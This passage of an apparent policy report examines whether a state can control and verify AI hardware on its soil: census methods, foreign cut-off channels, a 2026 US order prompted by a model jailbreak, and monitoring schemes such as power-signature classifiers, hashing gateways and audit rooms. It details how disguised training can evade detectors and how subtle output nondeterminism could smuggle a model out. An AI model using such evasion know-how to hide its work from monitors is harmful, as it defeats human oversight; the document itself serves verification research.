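### Measuring what a region could run

*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* defines the remaining measure, sovereign AI capacity, with almost no reference to nationality. The measure covers the limits on power, carbon intensity, water and network delay, as well as the capacity of the links between sites.

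Some limits, such as water permits, reduce capacity gradually. A site's hourly water use is the power its workloads draw multiplied by the litres it needs per kilowatt-hour, and it may not exceed the permit. Suppose the invented site needs one litre per kilowatt-hour and has a permit for 30,000 litres an hour. Its servers draw about 38,000 kilowatts at full load, but the permit covers only 30,000, so about 23,500 of the 30,000 accelerators can run. Under the carbon limit, however, the site may not run anything if the local grid's carbon intensity rises above the legal ceiling.

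Network delay limits where a workload can run. Light travels about 204 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a service that tolerates a one-way delay of ten milliseconds must run within about 2,000 kilometres of its users, measured along the cable. A region might be unable to use plentiful clean electricity in a remote area for such a service because the area is too far from users.

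This is the only one of these measures that covers whether the machines could physically run, so it is relevant to the sustain function. But an outside company's obligations enter the model only if someone records them, either by lowering the cap on power or by marking the site ineligible. If the operator's headquarters locked out all local technicians, the hypothetical site's calculated capacity would not change.

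### The case for counting

Such counts are cheap and need nobody's permission, which helps considerably because cloud companies keep the number of GPUs at each site secret. Anyone can check a result by looking at the same websites. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, worked with Oxford researchers to turn the count of cloud regions into a method for official statistics. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* argues that the method is reliable, transparent and inexpensive, but acknowledges that it shows which chips are present and not how many.

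The OECD has since automated the work. Its software regularly queries the cloud companies' public interfaces and records the GPU models on offer in each availability zone, a smaller unit than a region. Each zone gets one of four grades based on its best GPU. A zone with a few A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, gets the same top grade as one full of the much newer B300.

Repeating a census helps only if the method stays the same. Between the two Oxford censuses, the number of Chinese regions with AI chips fell from 27 to 22, although the researchers had added three companies to the sample. Adding companies cannot lower the count, so either some Chinese regions had stopped offering the chips or the researchers had changed how they counted. The OECD advises caution in comparing versions of its data.

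A host state can get better counts than outside researchers because it can require operators to report their figures. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Norway has made data-centre operators register with the government and give basic details of their capacity and workloads. Public counts may still be the best available option for comparing countries until many more governments do the same.

### Nationality as a stand-in for control

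All these measures except the physical model use the nationality of companies or technology as a sign of who might interfere. This has a legal basis, because international law allows a state to claim jurisdiction over its own companies even when they act abroad. The United States and China both have laws that use this principle to demand data from other countries. Richardson and colleagues call a company's nationality a "jurisdictional hook" and stress that a claim does not necessarily bring control. Control depends on whether the government can enforce the claim, whether the company cooperates and what agreements exist between the states.

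The nationality of a site's operator and chips also shows little about what the host state can do. A second 50-megawatt site could have the same foreign operator and the same chips as the first, but a control plane inside the country and local engineers who hold all the passwords. The two sites would look identical in the Oxford census and in the investment figures. But if the operator's headquarters refused to cooperate, officials could give orders to the engineers at the second site, while at the first they could do little more than cut the power.

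In Malaysia, a count by operator nationality would probably have listed the machines of DayOne's blacklisted tenant under Singapore, where its parent company is based. The pressure came from the United States, so chip origin would have been a better clue in this case.

Foreign companies may even strengthen the host state's position if they come from rival powers. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins argue in *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world* that countries connected to both US and Chinese cloud companies have a freedom of action they lacked when only one power dominated. Few countries may have this option, since Richardson and colleagues found both US and Chinese operators in only five: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. This freedom is also a form of bargaining power, which a control specification leaves out.

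Some of the researchers have begun to move away from the word "sovereignty". A talk at the University of Oxford presented work on "AI agency", a country's capacity to steer outcomes and make strategic choices while it still depends on others. The accompanying tool maps 101 measurable elements in six layers. It is far more detailed than three questions about location and ownership, but it still describes capabilities without testing them.

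None of these studies documents a government trying to exercise control. The closest evidence is Richardson and colleagues' record of setbacks, which affected 12 percent of projects and 36 percent of those in Russia, but these were delays, cancellations and trouble finding customers. To learn about control, researchers would need a dataset of government orders to data centres that records who resisted each order, how long it took to work and whether the effect lasted.

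## How can outsiders control hardware inside a state?

The nationalities of a data centre's operator and chips suggest which outsiders might interfere with it. Those outsiders also need a channel, meaning a practical way to affect the machines from abroad. The table applies the five main channels to the invented 50-megawatt site, with rough estimates of how quickly each would take effect.

| Channel | Who holds it | How fast it acts | Could the host state notice? | Could it block it? |
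|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control plane | Operator's headquarters | Minutes | Often only when machines stop | By cutting the link abroad, at a risk |
| Firmware and driver updates | Vendor | Hours after installation, or months if the vendor withholds them | It could see an update arrive but hardly judge its contents | It could refuse an update but not write its own |
| Expiring licences | Vendor or another software company | On the expiry date | Yes, from the contract | Only in advance |
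| Remote support and spare parts | Vendor and operator | Weeks to years | Yes | It could only delay the effect, with stocks and training |
| Orders from a home government | That government, through the companies | Hours to months | Not if the order is confidential | Rarely |

### From the control plane to spare parts

An engineer at the operator's headquarters can log in to the control plane and cancel a job, close a customer's account or shut down servers. Most servers also contain a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, which can turn off the main processors on a remote command. Shutting down all 3,750 servers this way might take minutes. Domestic telecoms companies own the fibre that carries the commands, but encryption hides what the commands say.

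To prevent a remote shutdown, the state could order the telecoms companies to cut the fibre. Whether that helps depends on where the control plane runs. If it runs abroad, current jobs might continue for a while, but nobody on site could start new ones. If a copy runs in the building, local technicians could take over, provided they have passwords that headquarters cannot cancel. An operator could also program the servers to stop when they lose contact with headquarters, in which case cutting the fibre would shut them down.

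The vendor can sign an update from abroad, but usually needs the operator's staff to install it. Officials can order the staff not to install a suspect update, though the machines then keep any security flaws it would have fixed. Knowing which updates are suspect is harder. A valid signature proves that the code came from the vendor unaltered, but not what the code does, and specialists could need weeks to analyse it. An off-switch built into the chip might not need an update, which is one reason for the dispute over China's allegation that Nvidia chips contain backdoors, which Nvidia denies.

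A vendor can also withhold updates, including those for firmware and for drivers, the programs that let a server's operating system use its accelerators. Old firmware and drivers keep working with old software, so the damage would build up over months, as new AI software stopped supporting the old versions and newly discovered flaws went unfixed.

When a software licence has an expiry date, the vendor can stop the program or limit its functions simply by not renewing the licence. Some programs check a date stored on the server they run on, and others must regularly contact a licence server, which may be abroad. Anyone with the contract can look up the expiry date. The host state can require operators to disclose these dates and can insist on long terms. Once a licence has expired, a domestic court could order the vendor to renew it, but the court could not generate a valid key if the vendor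 refused.

Support engineers abroad diagnose faults that local technicians cannot, and the vendor supplies replacement boards and accelerators. If both stopped, the site would lose capacity as hardware failed. The speed of the loss would depend on the site's spare parts and staff.

The US government has kept the option of restricting this channel. Its rules forbid anyone to use or service a controlled item that they know was exported illegally. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, issued guidance on which chip sales need a licence. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) reports that, under this guidance, genuine data-centre operators who otherwise follow the rules can keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice".

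### How US export law follows a chip

Suppose the operator and the vendor of the hypothetical site are both US companies. US export regulations cover US goods wherever they are, as well as many foreign-made chips that derive from US technology. An Nvidia accelerator made in Taiwan therefore remains under US rules after it reaches the host state. Its owner may need a US licence to send it to a third country, or to give it a new user or a new use within the host state.

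Export controls also depend on the buyer's nationality. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026).

A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent access to them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS narrowed this exception with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

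The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia accelerator of the 2022–23 generation scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. A Chinese customer renting 800 of the invented site's 30,000 accelerators would exceed it. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

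BIS also applies the rule to changes after the sale. If a data centre starts serving such a customer above the threshold years after buying its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if that company had no part in the purchase. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The main pressure on them is therefore the threat to their future chip supply. The rule gives BIS no technical means of stopping chips already running.

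The same rule puts pressure on host governments. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company and the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS adds that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Five days after the rule took effect, Malaysia advised its data centres to cut links with blacklisted firms.

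A host state can read a published rule, but it has little power to stop companies that want more US chips from obeying it. It could forbid them to comply, as European Union law has done for certain US sanctions since 1996, but the French oil company Total still left Iran in 2018 under the threat of US sanctions.

### When a US company holds the data

Other laws give a foreign government access to data without giving it control over the chips. In 2013, US investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. Congress settled the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud companies subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

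An investigator obtains a warrant or another legal order and serves it on the company in the United States. The company's staff then retrieve the data through its own systems. Nobody has to enter the host state, and its government may never find out. The company can ask a US court to cancel or change the order if it conflicts with foreign law, but the CLOUD Act's special procedure for this covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States.

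At the hypothetical site, US investigators could use this law to obtain a hospital's patient records, but not to halt the machines or decide what they run. The hospital could protect its stored records by encrypting them with keys that the operator does not hold. Encryption gives less protection while the machines are processing the records, because accelerators normally need decrypted data.

### The order of 12 June 2026

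In June 2026, the US government used export law to force the worldwide withdrawal of an AI service within hours. The US company Anthropic had released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with certain safeguards lifted, to a smaller group. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that somebody published a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, on 10 June. Amazon had also raised concerns about jailbreaking, and the administration said Anthropic had not responded seriously, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

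On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including access by its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that its other models remained available. The company also objected that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the known demonstration had found minor flaws that other public models could also find.

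The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays a Bloomberg report on the letter's contents. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. A government can act much faster by private letter, without such a review, than by publishing a rule or going to court.

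Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was valid. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on a Harvard Law Review blog, calls it a considerable stretch to treat a user's exchange with the model as a release of the technology. The user receives an answer but never the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June.

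Access returned in stages after talks between Anthropic and the government. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, which he reserved the right to change "at any time". The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was due back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and cooperate more closely with the government, MeriTalk reports. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

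Many Europeans took the order as a warning. Euronews published *'Wake-up call'* (2026) the next day, and G7 governments were discussing the order at their summit by 17 June. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) describes the allies as unsettled and the order as a boost to Europe's plans for technological sovereignty. The governments also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to US models. Later that month, the senior EU official Roberto Viola went to Washington to sign a declaration on AI supply chains. According to Reiners' *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (2026), his main request was a guarantee of future access to US chips and models, but the EU did not receive even an informal one.

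Anthropic withdrew a service, but nobody switched off any chips abroad. A hospital that used Fable 5 over the internet would have lost it that evening, even if every accelerator in its own country was working, while a hospital running its own copy of a freely available model at the invented site would have been unaffected. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the US government can stop foreign hardware, but strong evidence that it can make a US company withdraw a service from foreign users within hours and without consulting their governments.

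A similar letter about the accelerators at the invented site would raise different legal problems, because there is no new export or transfer to license as long as the chips stay with the same user for the same purpose. BIS could probably stop firmware updates and spare parts more easily, since those cross the border. To stop the machines themselves, it would have to find another legal basis or persuade the operator to shut them down.

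### A tax on data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026, President Donald Trump proposed "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build new AI data centres in other countries. He told reporters that otherwise "China will take all of them". Daly and Cooper (2026) report in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* that Trump gave no details of how the tax would work and had not yet told officials in his administration about it.

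It is also unclear how strict the measure would be. Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that Trump said both that the government would not allow companies to build abroad and that they could if they paid the tax. Trump also said a planned data centre in Finland would not go ahead. By early December, no executive order, rule or bill appeared to have followed.

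The proposal conflicts with the export rule that had taken effect the day before. In the five countries with the new licence requirement, that rule favours data centres owned by US companies, which are the ones Trump wants to tax. If both measures applied, a government in Malaysia or Brazil would find it harder to attract a US operator and would still need US approval to get chips for a domestic one.

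Even a heavy tax on construction would not stop the accelerators at the hypothetical site from running. When they wear out, though, the tax could lead the operator to decide that replacing them abroad is no longer worth the cost.

### How likely is a cut-off?

Reiners considers European fears of a "kill switch" overblown. On this view, the June order was a hasty reaction to a suspected jailbreak, and the administration used export controls because it had no other tool. Washington could coerce its allies in ways that did less harm to America's most profitable companies. A cut-off would also drive customers to competitors. The administration relaxed its controls on Nvidia chips for China in 2025 partly because it feared losing the market to the Chinese company Huawei.

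This is a good argument against a deliberate attack on allied data centres, at least in normal times, but it is less reassuring about accidents. According to Reiners, the June order was not an attempt to coerce Europe, but European customers still lost both models. A host state should therefore plan for orders that are not aimed at it, and for an operator that shuts down more than an order requires because it cannot separate the users it must exclude from the rest.

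*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Without clear rules, companies and foreign governments can't easily predict what conduct would lead to a cut-off.

Dependence on US technology remains even where domestic companies run the site, and it can also give Washington influence without any cut-off. According to CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), many countries are developing their own AI partly because they fear that Washington will change the rules or use this dependence as leverage. Reiners partly agrees, describing in the same article a US government that wants loyal customers but reserves the right to exploit its dominance.

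The two views are compatible. A cut-off may be unlikely because it would harm both sides, but it would usually harm the host state more, and both governments know this. A minister who drops a plan to tax the operator, or turns away a Chinese customer before anyone in Washington asks, has given up some control even though every machine is still running. Such decisions rarely become public, so the small number of known cut-offs is a poor measure of suppliers' influence.

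## Can a state find the hardware and see what it is doing?

A host state could ask the operator how many accelerators it has and what they are computing. To check the answer, officials need ways of finding and monitoring hardware that don't depend on trusting the company or the chips. They can use import records, electricity meters, aerial images, inspectors and devices attached to the building's cables.

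Most research on these methods concerns treaties between rival powers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a "verifier" could check that a "prover" follows agreed rules on large-scale AI, and divides the task into four goals. At the invented 50-megawatt site, the host state is the verifier and the foreign operator is the prover.

| Goal | Question for the host state | Control function |
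|---|---|---|
| No hidden data centres | Are there accelerators in the country that nobody has declared? | Locate |
| No undeclared work in known data centres | Do the declared jobs account for everything the 30,000 accelerators did? | Observe |
| Accurate descriptions of declared work | Did the job listed as a hospital's service really run the model that the operator names? | Observe |
| Declared work follows the rules | Does that model pass the tests that the law requires? | Observe |

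A state needs to meet all four goals, because a perfect record of one data centre is of little use if the operator has another that the state doesn't know about.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort. They distinguish between unilateral methods, such as satellites and espionage, and cooperative ones. Unilateral methods can reveal the broad shape of another country's AI industry, but seldom the details of its computations. A host state has an advantage over a foreign rival because its own law lets it send inspectors into data centres, but it still needs the operator's help to interpret what is on the machines.

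### Finding the accelerators

Accelerators usually enter a country through customs, so a state can start with import records. But international tariff codes group AI servers with other computers, and customs declarations normally list quantities and values rather than the serial numbers of the chips inside. The vendor and its distributors have better sales records, but they may be abroad and unwilling to share them. A state could require importers to report serial numbers, ideally with the rule in place before most of the hardware arrives.

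Officials could then build a register from the serial numbers. Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory until they are destroyed, with inspectors checking the location and owner of a random sample. Cameras and hard-to-copy identifiers would make it more difficult to swap chips. The register would at first miss hardware that arrived before it began, although officials might trace much of it later. Unlike Norway's register of data-centre operators, this one would have to list individual accelerators.

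A register covers only what owners declare, so officials need other ways to find hidden sites. The utility would know about a 50-megawatt load unless the site generated its own power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. Suppliers of chillers and other specialised equipment could also tell officials where they delivered it.

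Baker and colleagues regard all of these methods as supplements, because a determined owner could get around any one of them. But hiding a data centre tends to involve more people. An owner who builds one underwater to hide it from satellites, for example, may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such projects, and somebody there might talk. Small sites are much easier to hide, because a hall with 1,000 accelerators needs only about 1.7 megawatts, which would hardly stand out on an industrial estate.

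### From megawatts to a number of chips

A state can roughly estimate the number of accelerators at a known site from the utility's meter, without the operator's help. A server with eight accelerators draws 10.2 kilowatts at full load, or 1.275 kilowatts per accelerator. Cooling and other building systems also draw power, so the site's total is plausibly 1.1 to 1.5 times what its computers use. Dividing the site's total power by this ratio, and then by 1.275 kilowatts, gives the estimated number of accelerators.

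| Ratio of total power to computer power | Power per accelerator, with overhead | Accelerators in 50 megawatts | Power for 1,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.40 kW | about 35,700 | 1.4 MW |
| 1.3 | 1.66 kW | about 30,200 | 1.7 MW |
| 1.5 | 1.91 kW | about 26,100 | 1.9 MW |

The meter reading is therefore consistent with any number of accelerators from about 26,000 to 36,000. The operator's declared figure of 30,000 is within this range, but so is 31,000, so the state could not tell from the reading whether the operator had left 1,000 accelerators undeclared.

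Officials can narrow the range by installing separate meters on the server halls, which removes most of the uncertainty about cooling. But a server draws 10.2 kilowatts only at full load, so many half-busy servers can use the same power as a smaller number of busy ones. Accelerators that are switched off or still in their crates use no power. The calculation also assumes that officials know which generation of chips is installed.

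Inspectors therefore have to count the hardware in person. If checking the label on a server takes two minutes, eight teams could check all 3,750 in two working days, just within the 48-hour deadline in the earlier specification for locating the hardware. But a label does not prove that the server contains eight accelerators, and a software inventory would require inspectors to trust the machines. Opening every server would disrupt the site's work, but opening a random sample may be enough. If the operator had removed the accelerators from 125 servers, 1,000 chips in total, inspectors who opened 100 servers at random would have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of the 125.

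By checking a sample of the chips listed in the register, inspectors can discover that some are missing, but they can't find extra chips in a room that the operator never mentioned. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar problem at nuclear plants, so it checks their design for hidden rooms or pipes, including during construction. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. Inspectors would also look for unmetered generators and power cables that bypass the meters.

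### What electricity shows about the work

Power readings can also give clues about what the machines are doing. During training, the accelerators compute together and then exchange results about once a second, and the site's power demand rises and falls with this cycle. Inference (running a finished model for users) has no such common rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

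Programs called classifiers can learn to recognise such patterns. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, across ten types of model, in the MIT Supercloud Dataset. They used the cluster's power consumption and network traffic, and readings from inside the machines, such as how busy the accelerators' cores were. Nobody was trying to disguise the work. The survey also reports that accuracy falls when training is spread across several providers.

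A classifier that is 95 percent accurate could still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the invented site runs 1,000 jobs in a month, ten of which are undeclared training, and the classifier mislabels 5 percent of those ten and 5 percent of the rest. It would catch nine or ten of the undeclared jobs but also wrongly flag about 50 others, so about five in six alarms would be false. A regulator therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate as well as the overall accuracy.

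*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that no published study had measured the false-alarm rate of detection by power use alone. In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) published estimates in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, which tested a method on simulated readings from a meter outside the operator's control. The rhythm of power use during training drifts because one overheated or faulty chip can slow down all the others, so a test for a fixed frequency soon loses track of it. Their method uses a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

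With five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, so an ordinary billing meter that records 15-minute averages would not work. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1 percent rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site.

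Longer observation makes disguised training much easier to detect. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising training, and only one evaded the method, hiding up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods in its strongest form. With a full day of readings, the method still caught at least 87 percent of these disguised runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small-scale experiments, the disguise also roughly doubled the computing needed to train an equally good model, and at worst nearly quadrupled it.

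These results probably overstate what a meter on the main supply could do at the invented site. The data came from a simulated data centre, and other work with a similar cycle also sets off the alarm. The main training run in the simulation accounted for 90 percent of the peak AI load, whereas a customer who trained a model on 800 of the 30,000 accelerators would account for less than 3 percent. To notice that customer, officials would probably need meters on individual rows or racks, and the readings still would not identify the customer.

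Sensors closer to the chip give more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 accelerator and took ten million readings a second. Using 930 five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in the classifier's training data. They also tested four ways of disguising the work, and Kimpson and colleagues describe the method as robust against many evasion strategies but not all. A state would need about 30,000 probes inside the servers to get this level of detail for the whole site.

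Another approach uses the chip's own readings, so it requires trusting the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests it on 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as inference or non-AI work. Kimpson and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.2 percent, which falls to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads.

### How much work could remain hidden?

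A state may want to know how much computing took place as well as what kind. Power seems well suited to this, because every operation uses energy. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the numbers being processed, their format, the location of the data and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all of these, and a meter outside the chip shows only the total:

energy used = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

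Suppose, in made-up units, that a customer declares 100 operations and that an honest job of this kind could use 0.8 to 1.2 units of energy per operation. A total of 120 units would then raise no suspicion. If the job needed only 80, the other 40 could power 80 hidden operations at 0.5 units each. Uncertainty about cooling and idle power would allow still more, although the machine would also need enough spare time to run them.

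Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) made this calculation in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, using measurements from Nvidia A100 accelerators. They define β as the largest amount of hidden work that the power readings cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do if it ran the declared type of work all the time. In the worst case β was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a simpler number format, which the chip processes faster. The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper limit, but the hidden fraction could still be at least 0.41 if the work were arranged to match the expected energy use.

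The limits can be much tighter if the verifier can also re-run the declared work under known conditions. With the strictest set of additional restrictions, β fell to 0.059. At the invented site, that would equal the full-time work of about 1,770 of the 30,000 accelerators. This figure is only an illustration, because the A100 is an older chip and the calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran, which a power meter cannot confirm.

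Baker and colleagues describe a related method called compute accounting, in which the verifier adds up the declared work and checks whether it accounts for all the hours the accelerators ran. An accelerator of the 2022–23 generation can in theory perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second, but real programs achieve only part of that. The invented site has 720,000 accelerator-hours a day. Suppose its customers declare 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations for one day. If their software runs at 50 percent of the theoretical speed, this work takes about 580,000 hours, which leaves enough time for nearly 6,000 accelerators to do undeclared work all day. If the software runs at only 40 percent, the declared work takes practically all the available hours.

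A regulator who assumes the higher speed could therefore accuse an honest operator of hiding a fifth of its capacity, while one who assumes the lower speed could miss a large secret project. Baker and colleagues think better models of AI workloads could reduce the error. They conclude that methods based on external sensors suit situations where a fairly small share of undeclared computing does not matter much.

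### Fingerprinting the traffic

More precise checks require a record of the work itself that the operator cannot alter later. The traffic in and out of the data centre could provide one. For a customer-facing service, this traffic includes users' questions and the models' answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that would record the traffic without showing it to the verifier.

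The gateway relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data, and it works like a fingerprint. Anyone who has the data can calculate the same hash again, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data or, in practice, find different data with the same hash. The design works as follows:

1. All cables between the accelerators and the outside world pass through the gateway. It sits behind the point where the data centre removes the encryption used on the internet.
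2. The gateway overwrites parts of each data packet that could carry secret messages, such as arbitrary connection numbers. The operator and the verifier generate the replacement numbers together, so neither can choose them. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message too.
3. It calculates a hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre.
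4. A simple glass splitter on that fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator can thus check that no other information is leaving.
5. The operator stores the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator must supply matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work would have produced it.

Because the splitter is plain glass with no electronics, both sides can inspect it and do not have to agree on a chip they both trust. They must still guard the building and look for hidden transmitters to make sure that no other connection exists, a problem Cankaya and colleagues leave to others.

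Storage would be affordable. For 100,000 accelerators serving customers all year, they estimate that the operator would need to store about 1,260 petabytes, on hard drives costing roughly €22.5 million. They consider this a pessimistic upper limit, and it is still less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. The same calculation gives less than €7 million for the invented site.

A bigger weakness is that AI models' answers are slightly unpredictable. If the checking facility has to tolerate small differences when it repeats a computation, an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 accelerators working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a very large model in less than three days. At the invented site it would take about 15 days. The leak would shrink almost to nothing if the operator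 kept enough records for the facility to repeat each computation exactly.

The gateway makes it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it does not prevent the work itself. Making the results harder to remove may be enough if a customer wants to take a finished model home, but not if the operator intends to use the model on site.

Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, but a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Most of the components exist, and stock exchanges already use similar devices to record trading data. The researchers expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

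### Re-running samples of the work

The gateway produces evidence but does not evaluate it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a complete system that would do both, designed for a treaty between rival states such as the United States and China. Cankaya wrote the working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation.

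Devices on the network cables produce hashes much as the gateway does, and both sides store the hashes. The operator keeps the original data and writes a list that matches groups of hashes to jobs. At any later time, the verifier can choose some hashes at random. The operator then has to put the corresponding data into a sealed auditing room in the same building, along with the details needed to repeat the job exactly. These include the model, the chip type, the software versions and the number of requests the machine was processing together.

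The auditing room contains at least three separate computer systems. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each system checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether it followed the rules. The systems compare their findings, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. If there are no problems, the verifier may learn only that the chosen hashes passed.

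If the operator cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job or there may have been a technical fault. If the three systems disagree, no result leaves the room and both sides investigate. Cankaya acknowledges that faults can be hard to tell from cheating, and that a treaty would collapse if every software error counted as a violation. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate.

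Random checks need only a small amount of computing. If 3,000 random checks find no violations, the same arithmetic as for drills gives 95 percent confidence that no more than 0.1 percent of the recorded jobs broke the rules, no matter how many jobs there were. This applies only to recorded jobs. Catching a job that never sent anything through the monitored cables would require other checks, such as compute accounting.

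The physical requirements are considerable. Someone must continuously monitor who enters the building, which devices they touch, the recording devices' cables and the outer perimeter. Sensors would check for suspicious radio or sound signals. The monitored unit could be as small as a few hundred accelerators for inference, but for training it might have to include every participating machine. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost below 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent.

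Cankaya also considers replacing the auditing room with zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing the data. In one published test, a single A100 accelerator took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a medium-sized language model. At that speed, ten accelerators could produce about 1,100 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.28 percent of that day's requests broke the rules. Larger models would need more accelerators.

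MIRI invites corrections to its design, and no complete version of the system exists. Researchers have built some of the parts, including a program that exactly reproduces the rounding errors an AI chip makes when running one small model. Other parts are missing, such as a version of the packet-rewriting device with its functions fixed in hardware. Specialists would also have to test a prototype by attacking it before any government could rely on it.

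### If the operator refuses openly

Cankaya's system assumes a cheater who wants to remain undetected. Random checks strongly deter such a cheater because a single failed check can expose the cheating. A host state also has to consider an operator that openly refuses to cooperate, perhaps on its home government's orders, and could stop storing the data or ignore the challenges. Officials would know at once that they could no longer see what was happening, but they could not tell from the hashes alone which jobs were running.

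Electricity meters outside the operator's control would still work, and inspectors could still count the servers. At the invented site, the host state could probably tell that the machines were busy, and perhaps that most were training a model, but not whom they were working for. It could not meet the earlier specification for observing the site, which requires it to identify those customers. An operator that falsifies its logs is easier to deal with, because hashes are a record it cannot edit.

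People could fill part of the gap. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, partly because these need little new technology. Local technicians at the invented site might report an unlisted room or a cable that avoids the recording devices. But they may know little about the jobs the hardware runs, and the engineers who do are abroad, where the host state cannot summon them.

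### The cost to privacy

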